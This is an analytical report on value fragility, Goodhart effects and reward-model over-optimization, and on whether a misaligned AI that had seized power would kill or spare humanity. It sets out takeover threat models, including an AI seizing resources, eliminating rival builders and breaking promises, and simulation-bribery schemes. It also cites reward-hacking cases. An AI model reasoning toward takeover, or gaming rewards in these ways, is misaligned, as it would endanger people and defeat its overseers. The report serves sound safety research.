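Yudkowsky's claim that losing one human value could leave the future almost worthless is a special case of what Carlsmith calls value fragility. In its careful form, this is the claim that if two value systems differ even slightly, a future optimized intensely for one will be worth little according to the other. But a universe with as many paperclips as possible is also perfect for someone who only wants at least one paperclip to exist. Similarly, someone who cares only about preventing suffering would be content with a universe of paperclips or of bare rock.

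Carlsmith separates value fragility from the claim that agents with slightly different desires and convictions would still disagree after long and careful reflection. Either claim could be true without the other. Many kinds of mind might converge on the same values when they reflect, even if any remaining differences would lead to very different futures. Or small differences might survive reflection but hardly affect the future. The effect of a drifting AI on everyone else therefore depends both on which goals it holds after reflection and on how fragile value is.

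If both claims were true, most people would have reason to fear each other's ideal futures. For example, a utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible and one who wants as little suffering as possible agree about most everyday decisions, but with unlimited power, the first might fill the universe with bliss and the second might empty it of life. Carlsmith still thinks a great many people would use such power to make a future far better than one of paperclips. If he is right, value fragility doesn't hold for every small difference in values, and we need to know which differences matter.

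### Extremal Goodhart

The main argument for value fragility is based on extremal Goodhart, where a proxy tracks the true goal in ordinary cases but diverges from it in extreme ones. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Carlsmith's version of the argument has roughly these steps.

1. Within a limited range of options, the slightly wrong goal and the right one are correlated.
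2. A stronger optimizer searches a much larger range.
3. In the larger range the correlation breaks down, so the fact that an option is best by the wrong goal is no evidence that it is good by the right one.
4. The chosen option is therefore worth, on average, about as much as an option picked at random.
5. A random arrangement of all the matter and energy that a very powerful AI could reach is worth almost nothing.

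Carlsmith does not consider this conclusive, because it doesn't explain when or why the correlation would break down. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which it breaks down. An AI gives one of three answers to a question, and a proxy scores each answer partly on its quality and partly on an irrelevant feature that answer C has a lot of.

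| Answer | How often the AI gives it | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Across the AI's usual answers, the correlation between quality and score is about 0.88, so the proxy looks good. Suppose the AI writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The average quality rises from 0.74 with one answer to 0.84 with four, because A usually replaces B. It then falls to 0.81 with ten answers and to 0.47 with a hundred, because by then the AI has nearly always written C at least once. These changes come only from the amount of search, since the proxy stays the same.

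### A goal that leaves out one good

Scarcity is another reason for the correlation to break down. Suppose an agent divides 100 units of resources among food, shelter, medicine and clean air. Human welfare is the fourth root of the product of the four amounts, so it is zero if any of them is missing. The agent's goal has the same form but omits air, so it is the cube root of the product of the other three. At the start, air gets 70 units and the other goods get 10 each.

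| Food, shelter and medicine (each) | Clean air | Agent's score | Human welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 10 | 16.3 |
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 25.0 |
| 30 | 10 | 30 | 22.8 |
| 33 | 1 | 33 | 13.8 |
| 33.3 | 0 | 33.3 | 0 |

At first the agent helps people, because they have more air than they need and too little of everything else. After the second row, each gain in the agent's score lowers their welfare, and the last step, which raises the score by 1%, kills everyone.

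Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, which all compete for limited resources, and a robot's goal includes only some of them. If the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute left out of its goal ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could lower that attribute and use the freed resources to raise its own score.

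Whether this is a disaster depends on how low the minimum is. If air quality can't fall below a breathable level, people survive. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that the loss can be arbitrarily large if two conditions hold. Changing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Their example is a system that recommends content for a designer who cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of the four the system optimized, the designer eventually ended up worse off than at the start.

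### Heavy and light tails

Errors in a goal can also be spread across many options instead of coming from one missing good. Suppose an option's score is its true value plus an error that is independent of that value. The true value of the options with very high scores then depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution has a light tail if values become rare very fast as they get more extreme, as in a bell curve, and a heavy tail if they become rare slowly.

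For example, suppose that true value follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the errors follow the same bell curve, options that score 20 have an average true value of 10, because the most likely way to reach 20 is for value and error to contribute equally. If instead the chance of an error larger than x falls only as 1/x³, the chance of an error above 20 is 1 in 8,000, while the chance of a true value above 10 is less than 1 in 10²³. Nearly all the options that score 20 then do so because of error, and their average true value is barely above zero.

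Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved for broad classes of distribution that as the required score rises, the expected true value grows without limit if the errors have light enough tails and true value has no upper limit. If the errors have much heavier tails than true value does, the expected true value returns to the average over all options. That average is usually harmless if the options are a chatbot's answers, but not if they are ways to rearrange the Earth.

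Heavy-tailed errors can make further selection harmful, not just useless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found that if extreme errors are common enough, score and true value become negatively correlated among the highest-scoring options. As a rough guide, they advise against selecting a smaller share of options than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between score and true value. With a correlation of 0.9, this means keeping at least the top 49%. Selecting only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. They also suspect that an algorithm that changes its own environment can produce heavy-tailed errors through feedback, which would be a concern for any AI that reshapes the world.

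The result about light tails requires errors to be independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues give an example of how it can fail when they are not. True value again follows the standard bell curve. Options with a true value between −1 and 1 have bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of true value. But an extremely high score nearly always comes from an option with a true value between −1 and 1 and a large error, so the expected true value never gets far above 1.

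### When a small error costs little

Some small errors in an AI's goal stay small however strongly the AI optimizes. For example, a heating system set to 21°C instead of 20°C stops at 21°C even if it is extremely powerful. If the loss from missing the ideal outcome is a smooth, bowl-shaped function, a small shift in the target causes a loss proportional to the square of the shift, so halving the shift cuts the loss to a quarter.

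In the example of the four goods, the harm depends heavily on the kind of error. Yudkowsky's examples each remove a whole value, which the AI researcher Katja Grace has pointed out is a very particular way of being slightly wrong. Suppose instead that the agent's goal includes all four goods but weights them incorrectly, so that it gives air 24% of the resources instead of 25% and divides the rest equally. Human welfare falls by about 0.03%. If air gets 15%, welfare still falls by only 3%. If the goal omits air altogether, welfare falls to zero.

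This tolerance comes from diminishing returns in the agent's own goal, which give it a reason to provide some of every good. Without them, the agent, like the AI with 10,000 features, would put all its resources into the good with the highest weight, and an error of one percentage point could change which good that was.

If the wrong goal's score is within ε of the right goal's score for every option the AI can reach, then an AI that picks the best option according to the wrong goal loses at most 2ε according to the right one. This is because it can overrate its choice and underrate the best option by at most ε each. The bound holds whatever the shape of the goals and however thoroughly the AI searches. So strong optimization can turn a wrong goal into a disaster only if the two goals differ greatly on some option within reach.

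Whether a small error in an AI's goal is harmless or ruinous therefore depends on how large the error is for the options the AI chooses. A goal can be nearly right in every familiar situation and badly wrong in situations that only a powerful AI could create. Stronger optimization makes such a goal more dangerous because it lets the AI create more of those situations.

### The dispute about faces

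Grace's best-known objection to value fragility is an analogy with human faces. One could call faces fragile too, because a face looks wrong without a nose, but AI systems that learned to generate faces from photographs do not leave out the nose. Similarly, an AI that learned human values from examples might reproduce them in detail, even though nobody could write down a full list.

Soares replied that the relevant test is the image that a system scores as most face-like. A generated face that looks normal shows that the system has learned what typical faces are like. A powerful optimizer would search for the image with the highest score, which may not look human.

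Others answered that modern image generators draw samples from the distribution of images they have learned, so they produce typical faces even with more computing power. Searching for the image that a face detector scores highest would probably produce something horrifying, but people do not generate faces that way. Defenders of Soares countered that imitation alone can't take an AI far beyond human ability. To go further, developers use methods such as reinforcement learning, which reward whatever scores well and tend to bring the errors back.

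Grace's example is good evidence that AI can learn a complicated human concept without dropping essential parts. This weakens the case that a goal learned from people would lack something as basic as boredom. But it does not show that the concept would stay intact if an AI maximized it. Some planning systems that work like image generators let users compare weaker and stronger optimization by adjusting how much a score influences the plans they generate. As the score's influence grows, the plans score higher but become less realistic. So the dispute depends on whether a powerful AI would choose its actions more by sampling or by maximizing.

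### Over-optimized reward models

Developers often train chatbots by maximizing a learned concept of what people want. They build a reward model, a network that learns from human judgments to score answers, and then train the chatbot to score highly. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed that the gap between the reward model's score and true quality grows predictably as optimization continues. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says that true quality inevitably improves at first and then declines for a broad class of methods that generate several answers and pick among them.

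*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) is more cautious. Depending on conditions, true quality may rise throughout as optimization strengthens, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount still ranks them all correctly, so maximizing its score does no harm. The effect depends on whether the errors favour particular kinds of answer. In one recent case, a change to a prompt raised a model's score for explaining its reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0% because the model imitated the expected wording, but it became no more precise at identifying defects, its actual task.

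*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) traces a failure to a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Combining several reward models helps because they are less likely to share such a mistake, but *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that this does not eliminate the problem.

This evidence favours a version of extremal Goodhart in which errors depend on true value. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on random text, and one of them also on text written by a chatbot. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. If the errors were also independent of quality, stronger optimization should have kept improving the answers, so Kwa and colleagues suggest that high-scoring errors tend to come with features people dislike. However, the harm in these experiments was poor answers, such as useless apologies, which are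 very far from threatening anyone's life.

### How the survivable region contracts

For an AI of any strength, we can define a region like the survivable region, containing the goals that would leave humans alive if an AI of that strength pursued them. For a very weak AI, the region contains almost every goal, because such an AI can't kill everyone, whatever its goal. In the example with four goods, suppose people need at least 5 units of air. An agent that can move at most 65 of the original 70 units leaves people alive under any goal. Once it can move all 70, they survive only if its goal gives it a reason to leave at least 5.

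Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a similar comparison between incompetence and misdirected competence. A humanoid robot that acts at random falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random reward function rearranges the world, probably disastrously. They prove that, under certain conditions, a goal about outcomes is safe for a highly capable agent only if it contains at least

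(1/p) × D

bits of information about what people want. Here p is the best chance that a capable agent would have of bringing about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how much better a safe result is than what the agent would achieve with an uninformed goal. Suppose that the best possible outcome is worth 1, a safe one at least 0.5, and the result of an uninformed goal about 0.01. Then D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, a safe goal needs at least 2.3 million bits, because it has to identify good outcomes for a huge number of different circumstances.

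The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues also consider clusters of outcomes with the same value, but the values of different clusters are still independent. This assumption is doubtful for survival. An AI that understands what people are can tell whether they are alive in outcomes it has never encountered, so specifying a goal of keeping them alive might take far less information than the formula requires.

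More power can help people survive if an AI wants to protect them. For example, a strong enough AI could deflect an asteroid. But if an AI's goals give people no weight, its weakness may be their only protection. A weak AI's goals could therefore drift out of the survivable region without visibly changing how it treats people, and become deadly only when it gains power.

### Milder optimization

If strong optimization makes slightly wrong goals dangerous, an AI might be safer if it stopped short of the best option it could find. Marklund and colleagues prove a result that supports this idea, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, a little information about what people want is enough to construct a goal that does better than uninformed behaviour, provided the agent pursues it with the right amount of restraint. They do not show that every slightly informed goal would work,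 or how to find the right amount of restraint.

A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough. If the agent with four goods stopped at 90% of its maximum score, it would leave 10 units of air, and people would be better off than at the start. If it stopped at 99%, it would leave only 1 unit and they would die. The option with the highest score is also good enough, so a satisficer could still choose it, or build a maximizer that will achieve its goal.

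A quantilizer takes a set of ordinary actions, ranks them by how well they serve its goal, and picks at random from the top fraction q. This makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the ordinary set. In the example with three answers, a quantilizer that uses the top half picks the bad answer C 4% of the time, and its average quality is 0.88. One that uses the top tenth picks C 20% of the time, and its average is 0.80. A maximizer always picks C, so its average is 0.4. Quantilizers are safe only if disasters are very rare among ordinary actions, and even a small risk per decision adds up over many decisions. They also give up much of what a powerful AI could achieve.

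A goal can also saturate, so that further resources add little or nothing to it. An AI that can get 99% of the possible value from a single city has much less reason to take the rest of the planet. But the last 1% may still be worth pursuing if the AI gives up nothing it cares about to get it. And if any part of its goal never saturates, the AI will eventually use whatever resources remain for that part.

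Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider robots that leave unchanged every attribute their goals omit. In the example, this would keep the air at 70 units, but the agent could improve nothing, because the other three goods already share the remaining 30 units equally. The approach also requires the AI to know what it must leave alone, which is hard if nobody has a full list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can keep a robot useful by updating its goal often enough, but people could no longer correct an AI with decisive power this way.

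An AI might instead respect the autonomy of others and want them to shape their own part of the world by their own values. Its other values could then be quite wrong without ruining everyone's future, because it would not impose them everywhere. But respect for autonomy may itself be fragile, since it depends on the AI correctly identifying who counts as an agent and what belongs to them.

In his later essay on AIs with alien motives, Carlsmith grants that strongly optimizing long-term goals that are not exactly right would produce a nearly worthless world. He thinks motives about actions can be less exact. An AI that refuses to deceive people or seize power, for example, only has to recognize and reject such actions in the situations it meets, and does not need a perfect picture of the ideal future. Similarly, an image classifier can be reliable in daily use even though carefully designed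 images fool it. But Carlsmith warns that if the AI also has long-term goals, it may look for the nearest plan that its motives about actions do not rule out.

All these safeguards are part of what an AI wants or how it chooses, so drift could weaken them too. In the example, a satisficer whose standard drifted from 90% to 99% would kill everyone, even if its goal was otherwise unchanged.

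## How much concern for humans would keep them alive?

A very powerful AI could give human survival no weight, an overriding weight, or anything in between. How many goals would let humans survive depends on how much weight is enough for an AI to spare people, and that depends on what it would have to give up to do so.

### Why no concern at all is fatal

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares gives two reasons why an AI indifferent to people would kill them. One is the competition for matter and energy described earlier. Although there is far more energy elsewhere, an AI that wants as much as possible will take any source that yields more energy than collecting it uses, so it will use both the Sun and the living things on Earth. It could also kill people without touching them, because the Earth would freeze if it built a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the Sun.

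The other reason is that people who have built one superintelligent AI could build another, which might become a rival. Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to take people apart than to watch them closely enough to stop them.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who replied to Soares in the comments, thought ordinary industry was more likely to kill people than a Dyson sphere, because its by-products would wreck the Earth's climate. Waste heat alone could wreck it. Nearly all the energy that factories and computers use ends up as heat, and the Earth can shed more heat only by getting hotter. The heat it radiates grows with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so if an AI's industry released as much heat on Earth as the planet absorbs from sunlight, the average temperature would rise from about 15°C to about 70°C. Humanity now uses about one seven-thousandth of that much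 energy, and its use would pass that level after thirteen doublings.

All of this assumes that the AI's goal does not saturate early.

### The price of sparing people

An AI that built a Dyson sphere could leave a gap to let sunlight reach the Earth. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky estimated that the AI would give up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or one part in 2.2 billion. This is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun at the Earth's distance, or (6,400 km ÷ 300 million km)². The gap would have to follow the Earth along its orbit. If the collectors couldn't allow for that, the AI would have to keep a band open all the way round, losing about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the output. But people could live on much less light than the Earth receives. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight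 billion people need 800 gigawatts, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output.

An AI that keeps humans alive gives up mainly sunlight, but only while the Sun is its main source of energy. An AI that plans to spread to other galaxies loses more from delay, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that keeping people physically alive would probably slow the AI's growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He put the loss at well under a billionth of the resources the AI would eventually have. A rough calculation supports him. If expansion carried everything now reachable out of reach at an even rate over ten billion years, the AI would lose about 8 × 10⁻¹² of the total from a month's delay and about 10⁻¹⁰ from a year's. Christiano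 estimated that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing people.

The AI would also have to stop people from building a rival. Christiano thought that an advanced civilization could keep the chance of humans causing serious trouble far below one in a billion by using far less than a trillionth of its resources. Carl Shulman, a co-author of Forethought's study of lock-in, added in the same discussion that even several superintelligent guards per person would need little energy compared with that person's body.

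These estimates of what an AI would give up by sparing humans assume that it is patient and has already won. An AI still fighting for power might find that killing people improves its chances. If sparing them lowered its chance of success by one percentage point, the loss would be ten million times as large as a billionth. An impatient AI would also give up more if sparing people delayed it. If it values everything 1% less for each month it has to wait, a month's delay would make it lose 1% of everything it wants.

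### Does a low price help?

Christiano argued that when sparing people takes so few resources, an AI's need for resources hardly matters, and even a tiny preference for or against human survival decides whether people live. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. People would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods that they are fairly sure do not exist. He knew of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI would have no such preference about the civilization that created it.

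Yudkowsky argues that an AI would not necessarily spare humans just because doing so would take few of its resources. He compares the AI to the billionaire Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion. The fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth is equivalent to $77 of that fortune. Arnault will not send a stranger $77 merely because he can afford to. Even if he spent his whole fortune on random things at $77 each, he could buy only about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that.

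Some readers replied that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, and that an AI would have to save only one humanity, not billions of strangers. Another reader asked why an AI would single out humans from the other beings it could help, such as the many earlier generations of AI systems.

Yudkowsky is right that an AI wouldn't have a motive to keep people alive just because doing so would take few resources. But the fewer resources it takes, the weaker a motive can be and still save people, and Christiano is right that an extremely weak one would be enough. The disagreement is therefore about how often an AI's goals contain any such motive.

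### Dense and sparse goals

A toy model shows how much this matters. As in the discussion of near-orthogonality, a goal is a random direction of length one over d features of the world, so its weight on any one feature, such as human survival, averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d. The AI spares people if its weight on their survival exceeds what it would give up by sparing them, which we set at one billionth in the same units. The share of goals that spare people is then the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 10⁻⁹ × √d.

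| Features (d) | Typical size of the weight on survival | Share of goals that spare people |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻² | just under 50% |
| 10¹² | 10⁻⁶ | 49.96% |
| 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 46% |
| 10¹⁸ | 10⁻⁹ | 16% |
| 10²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | less than 1 in 10²³ |

With 10,000 features, a typical goal is almost perpendicular to human survival, yet the size of its weight on survival is ten million times what the AI would lose by sparing people. An AI would therefore spare people under nearly half of all goals. Nearly half instead give survival a negative weight, and an AI with such a goal would kill people even if it lost nothing by sparing them. Reducing that loss to zero would save people under only about 4 more goals in 100 million.

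The limit near 10¹⁸ features comes from assuming that the value the AI loses by keeping humans alive stays fixed while the weights shrink. If the AI would otherwise spend the resources on its favourite feature alone, this loss shrinks along with the weights, and about half of all goals would let humans survive however many features there are. If the same resources would advance every feature the AI likes, the loss grows with the number of features, and hardly any goals would let humans survive once there are ten billion features. Similarly, Arnault could fund at most a billion causes if each received a billionth of his fortune.

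In this model every goal is dense, which means it gives some weight to everything. A sparse goal gives weight to only k of D possible features and exactly zero to the rest. For example, if an AI cares about 100 features picked at random from a million, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that human survival is among them, and a 1 in 20,000 chance that it has a positive weight. With any other sparse goal, the AI would not keep humans alive if that meant giving up anything else it values.

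Random drift might turn a sparse goal into a dense one. If drift adds a small random amount to every weight, an AI that began with no concern for people soon gives them a small positive or negative weight. If drift instead multiplies each weight by a random positive factor, a negative weight stays negative and a weight of zero stays at zero, so an indifferent AI never comes to care about people.

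Christiano's view of AI psychology is close to the dense model. He expects an AI's preferences to form messily, as people's do, and to have many parts, which could include some concern for others. Yudkowsky and Soares lean toward the sparse model. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, they guess that AIs will not pick up a preference from every concept they encounter. They think the habit of doing so may be peculiar to humans and related to peer pressure and a tribal past.

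Neither model describes a trained AI well, because training does not choose features at random. People appear throughout the text that AI systems learn from, so an AI is more likely to care about them than about a random feature. Its concern is also more likely to be positive than negative if training rewards it for helping people. Greenblatt thinks an AI is unlikely to actively want to kill people, but that it might acquire strange preferences about them because they featured so much in its training.

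### When a small weight buys nothing

The toy model assumes that keeping humans alive means giving up a fixed share of what the AI values. For many goals, that share depends on how many resources the AI has. A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that a billionth of the universe might be an entire galaxy, with a hundred billion stars. Without diminishing returns, an AI would use that galaxy for whatever it values most, just as someone who much prefers peaches to apples and doesn't care about variety buys only peaches.

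Another reader gave a numerical example in which the AI loses 1 unit of utility for each living person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it uses. It would lose eight billion units by killing all eight billion people and gain only 1,000 by using the Sun, so it would give up the Sun to save them. But if saving them meant giving up a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, the AI would lose 10¹⁴ units, or 12,500 times what it would gain. It spares people only if that means giving up fewer than eight million stars.

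Whether humans survive depends on how the AI's utility grows with its resources. Suppose it can reach 10²⁰ stars and has to give up a billionth of them.

| Utility of R stars | Utility lost by giving up a billionth of 10²⁰ stars |
|---|---|
| R (linear) | 10¹¹ |
| ln R (logarithmic) | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 − 1/R (saturating) | 10⁻²⁹ |

With logarithmic utility, giving up a billionth of its resources lowers the AI's utility by the same amount however much it has, as the toy model assumes. With saturating utility, the loss shrinks as the AI gains resources, so almost any positive weight on human survival is eventually enough. With linear utility, the loss grows with the AI's resources, so a weight that protects people from an AI with one star may not protect them from an AI with a billion galaxies.

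Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he means being willing to give up a small share of one's resources, even if that share is large in absolute terms. He conceded that an AI that cares only about the final arrangement of matter would not spare people for this reason. But he thought human motives are often different, and that even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critic answered that this way of caring fits people better than it fits the kind of AI that reinforcement learning generally produces.

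The objection applies most clearly to an AI that compares whole futures and always picks the best. Carlsmith describes a different kind of motive, one about actions. An AI that refuses to kill people doesn't weigh their lives against what it could gain from a galaxy, so the size of the universe doesn't affect its choice. Nobody knows whether such a refusal would persist in a very powerful AI.

### The dispute over pseudokindness

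An AI that places some value on humans may still not protect the people alive now. If it merely likes having humans around, it might replace the current ones with others it likes more. A small concern for satisfying the preferences of weaker agents that already exist would help the current ones. Soares called this concern pseudokindness in a second exchange with Christiano in 2023.

Christiano argues that AIs might have a small concern for humans by comparing them with people. He thinks that people would together spend well over a millionth of their resources on the preferences of creatures too weak to demand anything, so it would be surprising if we could be confident that AIs will care a million times less. People evolved this concern without anyone aiming for it, so it can appear in AIs even if nobody knows how to align them. Such a small concern also takes so few resources to act on that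 there is hardly any selection pressure against it. And developers train AI systems to imitate people and to at least appear kind.

Yudkowsky has argued that human kindness depends on many accidents that AI training will not repeat, such as our ancestors' need to trade favours and their use of empathy to predict each other. But Christiano argued from the same list that if many separate causes each add a little kindness, other kinds of mind will probably have causes of their own. He accepted, though, that evolution shaped human motives before people were very clever, whereas training continues to shape an AI as it grows more intelligent. If kindness lowers the AI's reward, training could eventually remove that kindness.

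Soares mainly doubted whether a little concern would take a form that helps. As with the AI that grants every wish, some ways of satisfying people's preferences would destroy the people. He also doubted that people are pseudokind themselves. He expected that people who met a young alien species would teach it the meaning of friendship instead of giving it what it wanted. The website for *If Anyone Builds It* similarly argues that even people who love nature might edit out mosquitoes that kill children and parasites that cause agony, and that an AI that wanted to preserve humans might want to edit them too.

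Christiano replied that people who are trying to help another creature usually stop if it hates the help. He thought they could avoid doing anything the creature considers as bad as murder without having a full theory of what is good for it. Soares moved slightly toward Christiano's position, and came to think it somewhat more likely that an AI with random goals would keep people alive but warp them in some direction it preferred.

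Whether that counts as survival depends partly on the definition. Soares does not count an optimized facsimile of humanity as survival, and Greenblatt counts it as death if people are changed into radically different ones without their informed consent. Under a looser definition, more goals would count as letting humans survive, but the outcome would be no better for the people concerned.

Soares's objection is stronger against hopes for a good future than against hopes for survival. An AI could leave people alive without knowing what a good life is, as long as it cared about them as they are. One reader of *But why would the AI kill us?* suggested that respect for the boundaries of other minds would be enough for this. An AI with only that motive would not want to create humans if there were none, but it would avoid trampling those who already exist.

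Christiano's reasoning also applies better to an AI's first goals than to goals that have drifted for a long time. Training on human writing could give a new AI some concern for people. Once random drift has erased the effects of training, the human example is little evidence of what the AI's goals will be.

### What people have estimated

Several people have put numbers on these questions. All the estimates below assume that misaligned AI has taken over.

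| Who and when | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | about 50% that billions of people die |
| Greenblatt, 2023 | 50% that more than 99% of people die, which he later lowered to about 20% |
| Greenblatt, September 2025 | 25% that everyone dies; about half of all people die on average |
| Greenblatt, in a later comment | about 25% for something close to extinction |

In his 2025 estimate, Greenblatt thought it 85% likely that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because it cared or because others would reward it for doing so. He allowed a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, for instance because the AI was impatient or never got around to acting on it. That left about a 70% chance that the AI would have such a motive and that it would be enough. Some of the remaining risk came from the takeover itself, in which an AI might kill people to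 win or to stay in power.

In his later comment he separately estimated a 35% chance that an AI would care enough, without any reward, to spend more than one part in ten billion of its resources on keeping people alive. Another participant in that discussion put the chance that niceness would save people at no more than about 25%. A reader on Redwood's site gave a 1% chance that an AI's trained preferences would save them, and thought that if developers could make an AI care about people in a way that held up under strong optimization, the AI probably wouldn't have taken over in the first place.

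Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), expected either few deaths or extinction, with little in between. He argued that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, which would give the AI a reason to kill them all. By his figures, about 89% of people die on average if AI takes over. His figure for the worst outcomes also covers cases where a few people live on in zoo-like conditions, which this report would count as survival.

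These are personal guesses, and Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and very speculative. The guesses are also about AIs whose goals come from training, so they aren't estimates of what share of randomly drifting goals would let humans survive.

### When the survivable region is much larger

Suppose that, in the toy model, a good future requires a positive weight on ten particular features, one of which is human survival. If goals are dense, just under half are survivable, and about one in 1,000 is in the human-values region, with positive weights on all ten features. If goals are sparse, each involving 100 of a million features, one in 20,000 is survivable, and a fraction of about 6 × 10⁻⁴⁴ has positive weights on all ten. The survivable region is far larger than the human-values region in both cases, and a longer list of values would widen the gap. But the survivable region makes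 up a substantial part of goal space only if goals are dense.

Even with dense goals, a positive weight on human survival is enough only if the AI gives up little by its own standards to keep people alive, and if its concern is for people who already exist. If an AI had to meet three further conditions to spare people, each with an independent chance of one half, the share of goals that let humans survive would fall from a half to a sixteenth. That would still be far larger than the human-values region. But with linear utility and billions of galaxies within reach, the weight on survival might have to be so large that hardly any goals would qualify.

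## Would an AI that does not care about humans have other reasons to spare them?

An AI whose goals give humans no weight might still spare them because it finds them useful, suspects that someone is testing it, or expects a reward from elsewhere for leaving them alone. Even a weak reason could be enough, since keeping people alive might take a billionth or less of the resources of a patient AI that has already taken control. These reasons matter for drift because they apply to a great many goals. If they held for nearly every indifferent goal, humans would survive under a large share of possible goals, even if hardly any of those indifferent goals mentioned humans.

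### People as a resource

An AI that takes power before it has enough robots will depend on people to run its power stations, mines and chip factories. This need protects people only until machines can do the work and repair each other. If robots can at first do a thousandth of the labour the AI needs, and their number doubles every year, they can do all of it after ten years. If their number doubles every month, they can do it after ten months. Until then, the AI needs people with particular skills and those who feed them, but it doesn't need most people, and it could force the ones it needs to work.

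The workers might demand a promise of safety in return for their work. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its promises, since nobody could punish it for breaking them. This seems right for an AI with decisive power, so its need for workers delays the danger but doesn't remove it.

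An AI might also spare people for the information they provide. If it expects to meet aliens, or AIs that aliens have built, it would want to know what evolved species are like and what kinds of AI they tend to make, and humanity is the one civilization it can study closely. But it could learn much of this from records, tissue samples and simulations. The frozen brains of all eight billion people would fit in a cube about 225 metres on each side. The AI would have a reason to keep people alive only for what it could not learn from these sources, such as how their civilization would develop over the next ten thousand years. Each further century would probably teach it less, and it might prefer experimenting on captives to watching free people.

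Finally, an AI might preserve people to sell them. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022), Soares allowed that it might scan human brains and store the scans in case it met aliens who would pay for them. Kind aliens might then revive the people and give them somewhere to live. Soares stressed that this would mean relying on aliens to be competent and compassionate, and they might be neither.

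The wait would also be long. In his reply to Soares, *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi reasons that expanding alien civilizations are probably at least 100 million light years away, because if they were more common, one would already have conquered the Earth. Two civilizations that far apart, both expanding at nearly the speed of light, would meet after about 50 million years. Scans could stay in storage all that time, but a living population would need light and supervision. The AI would have a reason to keep people alive only if buyers would pay extra for people who had never died.

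### The suspicion of being tested

An AI that has just taken over may be unsure whether it is in a simulation. Rolf Nelson suggested in 2007 that people could exploit this doubt, and Bostrom later discussed the idea as "anthropic capture". In Matolcsi's version, a future civilization that has aligned its own AI simulates many societies that are about to build AI. If a simulated AI takes power but leaves people free on Earth and binds itself never to harm them, the civilization gives it ten real planets. If the AI harms them, the civilization gives it at most a server to run on.

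Let p be the probability the AI gives to being in such a test, s the value of passing it, and c the value of what it gives up by sparing people if its world is real. Sparing them is the better choice if

p × s > (1 − p) × c.

If sparing people means giving up one planet and passing the test would earn the AI ten, it gains on average by sparing them only if the probability that it is being tested exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%. An AI that mainly wants to go on existing has more to lose, because failing the test could mean being switched off. If it values its survival a billion times as much as what it would give up, a probability of one in a billion is enough.

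The AI may lose more from delay than from giving up the Earth. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose it at most one part in 100 million of the reachable universe, even if aliens are expanding too. That could be far more than ten planets, so he proposes giving the simulated AIs more than they expect to lose.

Soares objected that there is no evidence the makers of a simulation would reward mercy. They might reward an AI for achieving its own goals efficiently, or for filling the world with corkscrews. Any chance of a reward for killing people also offsets the chance of a reward for sparing them. If the AI thinks there is a 3% chance of a test that rewards sparing people and a 2% chance of one that gives the same reward for killing them, only the difference of one percentage point gives it a reason to spare them.

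Matolcsi answers that humanity's descendants would have an unusually good reason to simulate this moment in history, and would want the AI to spare people. He published the proposal partly so that a future AI would read it and take the possibility seriously. One reader objected that a victorious AI could also simulate its own early history and reward the copies that ignored humans. Matolcsi doubts that the AI would win such a contest, because some people would give up many planets to save one Earth, whereas an AI that values all planets equally would lose by giving up more than one planet to gain another.

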